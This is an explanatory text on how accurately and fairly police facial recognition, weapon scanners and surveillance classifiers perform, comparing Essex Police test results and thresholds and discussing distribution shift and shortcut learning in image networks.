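The matcher comes from Corsight, an Israeli company. It scores how alike two faces are on a scale up to 100, and Essex Police has set it to send an alert when the score is 55 or above.

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory used video from five days of live police operations in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The crowds included 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, which gave 3,988 chances to recognize one of them. The laboratory ran the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of the volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs.

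The study measured false alerts by rerunning the recordings with the volunteers taken off the list, so any alert on a volunteer had to be wrong. It did not count alerts on the roughly 132,000 other people in the crowds, because their identities were unknown.

Police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000, but a short list would have produced too few mistakes to count. The laboratory therefore scaled its results down. If each stored face has the same tiny chance $q$ of wrongly matching a passer-by, the chance of a false alert from a list of $N$ faces is

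$$1-(1-q)^N \approx Nq$$

as long as the result is small. A list one tenth as long should give one tenth as many false alerts. At threshold 55, the software wrongly flagged a volunteer on 0.17 percent of walks. That works out at one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000, and one per 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts counted | Expected false alerts, list of 18,000 |
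|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Criminologists at the University of Cambridge ran the other test in Essex. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during a live police operation. At threshold 55, the system correctly identified 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Wrong identifications were extremely rare in this test too.

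### Why one test found so many more people

The laboratory's test conditions made recognition easier. Volunteers had their watchlist photographs taken face-on, in even light, on the same day they walked past the cameras. The filming days were all sunny, and the organizers asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached. The Cambridge test, designed to replicate a real deployment, took place in winter with the police's own equipment.

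Conditions affected the results even within the laboratory's recordings. The software found 84 percent of listed volunteers on Oxford Street on July 7, 91 percent on the same street a week later, and 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus on July 28. But this nine-point range is far smaller than the gap of almost 40 points between the two studies.

The cameras may account for much of the rest. The laboratory's recordings came from other forces' operations, so its test didn't cover Essex's cameras and settings. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists changes that Essex made later, including new wide lenses and an increase from 50 to 60 pixels in the minimum size of a face in the live picture that the software will try to match. The teams may also have tested different versions of the software, since Corsight altered it after seeing the Cambridge results. The two studies differ in too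 many ways to show how much each factor mattered.

A small police experiment fits the lower figure better. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed that day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. During the operation, the system had flagged five people, one of them wrongly. The replay flagged the same five and four more. Staff thought these four looked like people on the list but couldn't be certain. If staff were right, the live system had found four listed people and missed at least four others.

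The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how many wanted people Essex's vans catch. The laboratory's figure is more useful for comparing matchers, because the laboratory used the same recordings to test the matcher that London's Metropolitan Police uses. That matcher also found 89 percent.

### What 100,000 passers-by would produce

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. At the laboratory's rates, the police would get about 18 true alerts and 18 false ones, a precision of 50 percent. At Cambridge's rate of finding people, they would get only about 10 true alerts, and precision would be 36 percent if the false alerts stayed at 18. The low base rate limits precision here, as it does for license plates.

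With a list of 1,800 people, the expected number of false alerts falls to about two. If the same 20 wanted people still walked past, precision at the laboratory's rates would rise to 91 percent. But if the police shortened the list by removing people at random, only about two of those 20 would still be on it, and precision would stay near 50 percent. As with lists of stolen cars, removing entries for those unlikely to pass the camera helps most.

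In this example, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would cut the false alerts on the longer list from about 53 to 5, but the system would miss one more of the 20 wanted people. Essex would benefit less because its lists average only about 2,000 faces and so produce few false alerts. The police's chief scientific adviser recommended against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders.

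The adviser also considered a lower threshold of 51. According to Jennings, he concluded that finding 1.7 percent more people was not necessarily worth 0.23 percent more false alarms. The 0.23 percent figure seems to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000. With a list of 2,000, the increase would be about one extra false alarm per 39,000 passers-by, so the lower threshold seems likely to add fewer false alarms than his comparison suggests.

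A threshold also suits only the software it was tested with. Essex Police had earlier said it would use a threshold of 0.6 or above to treat different groups equally, but Biometric Update points out that this number came from the laboratory's test of the Metropolitan Police's NEC matcher, which scores faces differently from Essex's.

### What happened on the streets of Essex

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Essex Police scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. Jennings reports 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. About 99 percent of alerts were correct, but if Cambridge's figure applies to these operations, the system missed roughly as many people on the watchlist as it correctly flagged.

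Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 after a pause. By the end of July the force had scanned another 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, and 173 alerts had led to 57 arrests. Corsight, which supplies the software, announced that there had been no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

These records are better than the laboratory's results would predict. At the laboratory's rate, lists of about 2,000 would have produced some 50 false alerts before the pause and seven or eight after it. Essex recorded four before the pause and none after it.

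The laboratory's estimate is very uncertain because it rests on seven false alerts from three volunteers. The rates it reports for each group imply that one woman set off five of the seven. The estimate is 0.17 percent, and its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance, is 0.13 percentage points. With two fewer false alerts, the result would have been one in 8,000 instead of one in 5,700. The mix of faces also matters, because none of the white volunteers set off a false alert at threshold 55, and Essex has a larger share of white residents than the volunteer group had.

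The woman's five alerts also raise a problem with the scaling. If she resembled one particular person in the archive, that person would have a one in ten chance of being on a list of 18,000. The average risk of one in 5,700 would then be too high for her on most such lists, where she would set off no alerts, and far too low on the others, where she would set off an alert about every second time she passed.

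The way Essex Police counts alerts may also make its record look better. It publishes separate figures for 16 deployments, which used lists of 1,872 to 2,645 faces. The deployments produced 145 alerts, all counted as correct, but only 118 "positive interventions". Where officers didn't stop the person, the police could check the match only by looking at the pictures. One of the 16 entries lists an "incorrect intervention" but zero incorrect alerts, with no explanation of what went wrong.

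Some of the four false alerts before the pause were errors that the laboratory could not have found, because all its watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody pictures. In the Southend case, someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. The other three alerts occurred within nine days in August 2025. The first came from another tiny file, which the system should have rejected. The second came from a picture of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a missing child whose picture showed only a side view of the face. It scored 75.46, so no threshold in the table above would have stopped it.

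Essex Police gives a different account on its website. It blames poor-quality images for all four false alerts and puts the number of faces scanned at "more than 108,000", although the impact assessment gives almost 2.6 million. It also puts the likelihood of a false alert at less than 0.2 percent, "equating to" fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2 percent is one in 500. The percentage seems to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000, and the one-in-57,000 figure from its list of 1,800.

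### Did the matcher treat people equally?

Both studies found that the Essex matcher was best at recognizing Black men. In the laboratory's test, it recognized 94 percent of listed Black men and 86 percent of listed white men. The overall gap between Black and white people was three points in that test and about ten in the Cambridge study. The Cambridge study also found that the matcher recognized men more often than women, while the gap between the sexes in the laboratory's test was two points.

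Cambridge called its racial difference statistically significant, meaning chance would rarely produce one so large, but the laboratory did not call its own smaller difference significant. Part of that smaller gap may come from location, because more Black volunteers attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best for everyone.

This kind of difference makes enforcement unequal, though it does not lead police to innocent people. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, said in an interview that an offender who passes these cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

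There is less evidence on false alerts. At threshold 55, the laboratory's software wrongly flagged only three volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. That is too few to test for a difference between groups, so the laboratory's finding of no significant variation is weak evidence that none exists. Lower thresholds produced more false alerts and a clear difference between groups. At 45, with the full list of 180,000, the false positive rate was 5.0 percent for Black women, 1.8 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for white people.

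The laboratory calls a matcher equitable if any significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected. The Essex matcher failed this test at threshold 50 with a list of 18,000. Black women could expect a false alert about once in 375 walks, while national police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000. The matcher passed with a list of 1,800, because the rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700.

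Four of the six wrong identifications in Cambridge's study were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the actors. If race made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. Wilding and Booth quote the study as calling this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". In a summary for the police, however, Jennings states there was no disparity in incorrect identification.

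The two kinds of inequality make it harder to choose a threshold. The Cambridge researchers suggested setting it below 55, and Essex Police accepts that this might narrow the gap in who gets recognized. But the laboratory's results suggest that the additional false alerts would mostly affect Black people, especially Black women.

Essex Police kept 55. The force told journalists that it had paused its deployments because of potential bias, and the impact assessment also lists the three false alerts in August as a reason. The force has since reviewed its earlier operations and reports no sign of unequal outcomes. But it does not normally record the race of people on its watchlists, so it can't tell whether the system finds the same share of listed people in each racial group.

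Before these studies, Essex had relied partly on test results that Corsight supplied. According to those results, an American government test in 2022 found that Corsight's matcher had the smallest racial differences of any submitted. Even in those figures, the false match rate was about one in 900 for Black women and one in 2,000 for white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the American institute that ran the test held no information to support the figures Corsight cited.

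### The national database test

Differences by race were much larger in the face-matching software that police use to search the Police National Database's custody photographs for an unknown suspect. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, has its own scoring scale from 0 to 1.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with photographs of the same 401 volunteers, including selfies and pictures taken with a police-style phone. The pictures were sharp and large. The software ranked the correct photograph first in all but three of 3,513 searches where the person was in the archive.

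We can infer little from that result about what happens when the suspect is not in the archive. Without a threshold, the software still returns the nearest faces, all of them wrong. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the archive and counted how often at least one face scored above the threshold.

| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
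|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, a search with a Black woman's photograph was about 25 times as likely to produce a false match as one with a Black man's. The false match rate was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those over 41. The rate for white people, 0.04 percent, is too small to measure precisely, so the exact ratio between the rates for white and Black people is uncertain, but the laboratory found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

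A threshold of 0.9 removed all the false positives in the test. It also made the software miss 13 percent of Black people who were in the archive, compared with 9 percent of white people and 2 percent of Asian people. The Essex matcher, by contrast, found Black people more often than white people. A police force therefore can't use the direction of bias in one matcher to predict the bias in another.

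A false match in this kind of search mostly affects the person whose old custody photograph comes up, not the person in the submitted picture. The two people usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated who would come up in false matches if the searches had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. White men were about 69 percent of those arrested, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 29 percent of the top false matches. Asian men were 7 percent of those arrested but would make up 27 percent of the top false matches.

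The real database is roughly a hundred times as large as the test archive, so each search has more chances of a false match. But the test archive contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. If the real database has a smaller share of Black women, there would be fewer faces for a Black woman's photograph to match by mistake, and the real gap between groups could be narrower.

### The dispute over the threshold

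Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, a year before the laboratory's report came out. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. In October it reversed the order because police forces complained about getting fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Ministers first heard about the bias the same month, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

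Council documents show that the higher threshold reduced the share of searches that gave a possible match from 56 to 14 percent, and describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Peter Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is only useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. The Home Office answered that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

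We don't know how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by less than one percentage point. If the same happened in real searches, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But police often submit blurred or badly lit pictures, and even a correct match may score low when the picture is poor, so both sides could be partly right. The police could check by rerunning searches from old cases in which they later confirmed who the suspect was, using both thresholds.

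The Home Office and the police council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table is closest to current practice. The Home Office has bought a replacement matcher that it says has no statistically significant bias, and expected to have it working in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors were still reporting in November 2026 that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

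### Weapon scanners and crowd cameras

Scanners for hidden weapons have a much higher false alarm rate than the face matcher in Essex. In 2024, New York tested scanners from the American company Evolv in its subway. Passengers walk between two pillars that produce a weak electromagnetic field. Metal objects disturb the field, and a classifier determines whether the disturbance is more typical of a weapon or of items like keys and a phone.

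The New York City Police Department reported that a 30-day trial at 20 stations involved 2,749 scans. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. About one alarm in eleven was correct, and about 4.3 percent of passengers set off a false one. At that rate, a million passengers would cause 43,000 false alarms, and someone would have to search a bag or a coat each time.

The trial shows nothing about how well the scanners detect guns. There may have been no guns to find among so few passengers, or the scanners may have missed some. Testers would have to carry guns through the scanners to find out.

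At the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French authorities tested software that scanned footage from ordinary security cameras for events such as abandoned bags, people in closed areas and dangerously dense crowds. The law that allowed the experiment did not permit face recognition. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior French judge, reported in January 2025 that the results varied widely with the task, the place and the position of the camera.

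The software did fairly well at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way, but poorly at detecting abandoned bags. On the national railway's cameras, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 percent were false and only 21 alerts were relevant. Abandoned bags are probably harder to detect partly because whether a bag is abandoned depends on where its owner is, and the owner may be standing a few steps away. To detect an intruder, the software only has to detect a person on the wrong side of a line that the operator has drawn on the picture.

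## Why do classifiers that pass their tests fail after installation?

The crowd-monitoring software in Paris did well on some cameras and badly on others. Such differences are common, because a test score only measures performance on images similar to the test images. Developers usually set aside a random part of their images for testing and train on the rest. The test images therefore come from the same cameras, roads and seasons as the training images, but after installation the images come from somewhere else.

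### Three ways the images can change

Statisticians describe a source of images by its distribution, meaning how likely each combination of an image $x$ and its correct answer $y$ is. Call the distribution behind the training images $P$. Training looks for a network $f$ with a low average penalty under $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for one image, such as $-\ln p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that $P$ might produce. A random test set gives a good estimate of $R_P$, but a road authority needs to know $R_Q$, the average penalty under the distribution $Q$ that its own cameras produce. When $Q$ differs from $P$, which is called distribution shift, a low $R_P$ doesn't guarantee a low $R_Q$.

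Sometimes the pictures look different after installation than they did in testing, but the right answers stay the same. Fog, darkness and a new camera angle all cause this. It may have affected Roseville's plate readers, which hung higher and farther from the traffic than recommended. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, mentions lane markings partly covered by snow and road signs partly hidden by a branch, which human drivers recognize easily.

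A classifier's precision can also fall after installation because what it detects becomes rarer. The hypothetical phone camera in the first section had a precision of 60 percent when one driver in 100 was holding a phone. If fines reduce that to one in 1,000, its precision falls to 13 percent, even though the network classifies each picture exactly as before.

The correct answer for the same picture can also change. If a new plate design has a digit where the old one had a letter, a round character in that position is now a zero instead of an O. If phones that fold to the size of a wallet become popular, some dark rectangles that would once have been wallets will be phones.

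### How accuracy can fall when nothing gets harder

A camera's images usually come from a mixture of conditions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write the distribution as a weighted sum, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where each $P_d$ covers one condition, place or camera and $q_d$ is its share of the images. If the network gets a share $a_d$ of the images right in condition $d$, its overall accuracy is $\sum_d q_d a_d$. That sum can fall when only the weights change, as in this invented example:

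| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 98% | 80% | 45% |
| Night | 90% | 18% | 40% |
| Fog | 70% | 2% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | | 96.0% | 90.6% |

The network is as accurate in each condition as it was in the test, but it makes more than twice as many errors overall. Its weakness in fog had little effect on the test score because only one test image in 50 was foggy.

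If a vendor publishes accuracy for each condition, a buyer can do this calculation for a particular road before installation. The calculation can't account for conditions missing from the test, because $a_d$ is unknown for those.

### The first large tests

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how bad weather and poor image quality affect classifiers. They used the test photographs from ImageNet, a collection for comparing classifiers on 1,000 categories of object. With a program, they made altered copies of each photograph, each with one of 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, motion blur, snow or fog, at one of five strengths. They called the resulting collection ImageNet-C.

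On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet, an older network. On damaged ones, it made about 77 percent as many. Damage raised the error rate by almost the same amount in both networks.

Koh and colleagues warn that a network that copes with artificial damage, such as computer-generated fog, may still fail when real conditions change. Their WILDS benchmark uses ten real-world datasets instead. In one of them, a network learned to recognize 182 animal species in photographs from more than 200 automatic wildlife cameras. These cameras are fixed, like most traffic cameras, so each has its own background.

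The team scored the network by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. F1 is high only when precision and the true positive rate are both high. The network scored 47 on new photographs from the cameras used in training and 31 on photographs from other cameras.

These results can't show how often a new location lowers a classifier's performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose collections in which performance dropped. They left out several in which it did not, including one on recognizing objects from cars in new places.

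A low score at a new site may also mean either that the network is unprepared for the site or that the site is difficult for any network. To find out which, Koh and colleagues recommend training a second network that includes images from the new site in its training data, then testing both networks on the same new images.

### When a network learns the wrong feature

During training, a network can lower its penalty by using any feature that tends to accompany the right answer, even one unrelated to the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Similarly, if most of a phone classifier's training pictures of phone users came from one gantry, it could learn to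 treat the road surface there as a sign of phone use, which would help it only at that gantry.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to name the object. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22 percent of the time. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a score of 0.64 for "Indian elephant".

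The team then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The retrained network classified images by shape 81 percent of the time and was more accurate under most kinds of image damage. This suggests that the original training pictures had caused much of the network's reliance on texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the false texture in the mixed pictures covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

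| What they removed | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape (picture cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled) | 28% | 62% | 76% |

The percentages are shares of each classifier's accuracy on intact pictures. When the researchers smoothed away texture instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy, so it depended mostly on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a wheel, rather than texture.

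Both teams found that the older networks relied on small details much more than people did. This may partly explain why phone-detection cameras flag wallets and glasses cases, though neither team tested them.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

Even with good training data, the developer can't tell from the test score which features a network has learned. Two networks may get the same score using different features and then behave differently on images from a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

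In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the images. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so some networks were right far more often than others. The small differences on the ordinary test did not predict which networks would do well on the pixelated photographs.

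The team found the same problem in a medical classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A police force that chose a threshold on its old cameras could similarly get a different balance of false alerts and misses on its new ones, depending on which version the vendor shipped.

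More recently, Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, trained four kinds of network on Brazilian vehicle photographs, three times each. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.35 points of macro F1 when the training data included every source, but between 1.4 and 1.9 points when the test images came from sources missing from training. Three runs are few for measuring a spread, but the spread increased in all three tests on new sources.

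### What happens on new traffic cameras

*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend, using images from 3,679 cameras in Bengaluru, India. It reports mean average precision, a score for how well a detector finds vehicles, avoids false boxes and places its boxes accurately. A detector trained on Chinese highway cameras scored 33.6 percent on the Bengaluru images, while a detector of the same design trained on Bengaluru images scored 83.8 percent.

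The test counted only cars, buses and vans, which appear in both collections, so unfamiliar vehicles such as auto-rickshaws can't explain the whole gap. The labels may explain some of it, because the local detector learned from labels made in the same way as those in the test, by volunteers correcting boxes that another detector had drawn. All the images are from daylight hours, so the local detector's 83.8 percent may not hold at night.

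Camera height affects accuracy, as does the country. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports that a detector trained on general photographs placed its boxes less accurately in images from elevated roadside cameras, and that further training on real roadside images helped.

In the Brazilian study, the change of images mattered more than the choice of network. One task was to judge whether enough of a vehicle was visible to identify its make and model. The best network, trained on fixed traffic cameras and tested on other kinds of camera, got 96.8 percent of the images right. Only 2.4 percent of those images were unsuitable, so a program that answered "suitable" every time would have got 97.6 percent right. The network's macro F1 was 69, and its F1 for the unsuitable images alone was 47.5.

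The share of unsuitable images had changed here, along with the appearance of the images. Among the traffic-camera images used for training, 16 percent were unsuitable, nearly seven times the share in the test, so the low F1 is partly a base-rate effect. Telling the front of a vehicle from the back transferred much more easily, and the best network was right 99.2 percent of the time on the new cameras.

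License plate readers can also transfer well. *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion* (2026) tested a range of readers on four collections they had not trained on. On average, the readers recognized between 94 and 99 percent of plates in three collections and 61.5 percent in the fourth, which had the most varied plate layouts and many tilted plates. A buyer who saw only the overall average of 87.7 percent would not know that the readers did much worse at one kind of site.

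### Surveillance video and bad weather

Some surveillance software learns what a scene normally looks like and flags anything unusual. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested how well this works when the scene changes. A program stored the normal frames from one video collection and scored new frames by how little they resembled the stored ones. The test covered four video collections and four pretrained networks for comparing frames.

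The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC averaged 0.70 when the training and test frames came from the same collection and 0.50 when they came from different ones. For some pairs of collections it was well below 0.5, because the program scored the new scene's ordinary background as more abnormal than the bicycles or running people it was supposed to flag.

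Rashidi's detector was deliberately simple, but more elaborate ones also transfer badly. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that learns from videos labelled as normal or abnormal. When trained on one video collection and tested on another, it beat every rival, but its AUC was about 0.56 in both directions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

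The simple detector would have been impractical even on familiar scenes. With its threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of abnormal frames, it typically also flagged nearly three quarters of normal frames, which is about 26,000 frames wrongly flagged an hour at ten frames a second. A real system would merge many of these into one alert, but merging would not make a detector with that error rate useful.

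There is less evidence on real bad weather, because the test collections are small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one well-known set of real fog images has only 101 images. If a classifier got 70 percent of them right, its true accuracy in such fog could plausibly be from 61 to 79 percent. Researchers often add artificial fog to clear photographs to get more images, but the doubts about artificial damage apply to these images too.

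### Have larger pretrained models closed the gap?

Larger models have narrowed the gap for damaged photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a bigger network trained first on a much larger image collection and then on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% | 52.0% |

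Motion blur lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 66 points and that of BiT, a larger model, by 35. BiT's results still varied from one training run to the next, and on low-contrast pictures they varied more than ResNet-50's.

Newer pretrained models have helped less on surveillance cameras. All the detectors in the Bengaluru comparison, including the one that scored 33.6 percent, had first trained on COCO's general photographs. Sharma and colleagues also tried Grounding DINO, a large detector that looks for whatever categories the user types in. Without local training, it scored 13 percent on 3,000 expert-labelled Bengaluru images, possibly in part because some of the vehicle categories are specific to the region. The best detector trained on footage from Indian dashboard cameras scored 46 percent on the same images.

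In Rashidi's test, the pretrained network DINOv2 had the highest average score on familiar scenes and the lowest on new ones, probably because it had captured the familiar background in more detail than the others. But the four networks' scores on new scenes differed by only about 0.02, so the safest conclusion is that none of them worked there.

A large model can also help without running in the camera, by labeling training images for a smaller one. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used SAM3, a foundation model that outlines objects, to label driving images from 25 combinations of route, weather and light. Training YOLOv8 on those labels made it substantially better in bad weather without making it larger. But if SAM3 misses a pedestrian in the rain, YOLOv8 may learn to miss similar pedestrians.

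### Why nobody notices

A phone classifier that is shown a hairbrush must still choose "phone" or "no phone", and its choice may get a high score. This is because the formula that turns raw numbers into scores uses only the differences between them. Suppose the hairbrush produces a raw −1 for "phone" and −4 for "no phone". Both numbers may be far lower than anything a normal picture produces, but the score for "phone" is still

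$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

An operator would see a confident alert. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists such misplaced confidence among the main hazards for self-driving cars, and mentions networks that "detect" pedestrians or cars floating in mid-air. A later section covers methods intended to recognize unfamiliar images during use.

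Missed targets are even harder to notice. If a phone-detection camera's lens gets dirty and the classifier misses half the offenders it used to catch, fines fall, and the authority may well conclude that drivers are behaving better. Officials in Victoria could not rule out missed detections as an explanation for their own falling offence rate.

### Old software and untested updates

A classifier can become less accurate after installation because the world changes after it is trained. In one of the WILDS datasets, a network learned to identify buildings and land use in satellite images taken before 2013 and was then tested on images from 2016 or later. Its accuracy was 32 percent in the region of the world where it did worst. When the researchers replaced some of the training images with recent ones, accuracy in the worst region rose to 49 percent. New phones, vehicles and plate designs could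 make a roadside classifier outdated in the same way.

Users of old software also miss improvements. The UK's Police National Database was still using version 5.5 of Cognitec's face matcher, released in 2020, when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Until 2025, police in New South Wales used a Cognitec algorithm that they had licensed in 2011 and never updated.

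Cognitec says its updates have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The company benefits from selling upgrades, but American government tests partly support its claim. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, the false match rate of Cognitec's submissions fell from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 0.5 percent in 2024. Neither submission was the version in the UK database, so the figures don't show exactly how many errors an update would have prevented there.

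Updating carries a different risk, because the old test results are for software that is no longer in use. Corsight changed its face matcher after the Cambridge study in Essex, so that study's figures may not apply to the current version. D'Amour and colleagues' experiment shows that even retraining on the same data can change how a network behaves in poor conditions without changing its ordinary test score.

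Cummings describes a similar mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX. Versions of the 737 had been flying for more than fifty years, and people assumed that the new control software did not need to be treated as a new component. A traffic camera can keep its approved housing, lens and position for years while its classifier changes several times.

### Which remedies work?

Additional training data helps most when it comes from many different places. The Chinese highway collection has 1.2 million labelled boxes, more than twice as many as the Bengaluru one, but it covers only about 8,250 vehicles at 24 locations. Extra frames of the same car on the same road do little to improve a network's performance on other roads. A small collection of Indian traffic-camera images had the same weakness. Detectors trained on it scored at most 39 percent on the expert-labelled Bengaluru images, less than the best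 detector trained on Indian dashboard-camera images, even though the traffic-camera viewpoint was closer to that of the test images.

Cummings doubts that more data can solve the problem, because each new sensor and each new condition requires another round of collection. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) proposes a way to choose which data to collect. A large AI model analyzes recordings of failures and suggests a cause for each, and a second model groups the causes into types. Developers can then gather more examples of the most common types. The suggested causes agreed with those of experts in 76 percent of simulated robot failures and 57 percent of real ones. The method needs recordings of failures, so it cannot explain why a phone-detection camera misses offenders if the camera deletes the pictures it rejects.

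Developers have also tried training networks to ignore the peculiarities of each camera. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods on the wildlife photographs. One raised the score on new cameras from 31 to 33, and the other two lowered it to 24 and 15. Other methods adapt a network to a new site without labels, but *DRAFE* (2026), a paper on traffic detection across cities, notes that they still need images from that site during training. The vendor therefore can't finish training the network before the customer has chosen where to put the cameras.

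How much each remedy can help depends on the type of change. If only the frequencies have changed, the authority can often keep the network and choose a new threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the objects that a detector misses in fog or rain. A lower threshold would recover a pedestrian whose score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, but not one for whom the detector produces no box. It would also produce more false positives.

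When meaning has changed, some of the old training labels are wrong for the new task, and adding more old data makes the classifier worse. *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes a plate reader that learns the usual patterns of characters on plates and uses them to correct doubtful reads. It did well on plates from several countries. But if a country introduced a new pattern, such a reader might wrongly change its readings of the new plates to fit the old pattern until its developers retrained it.

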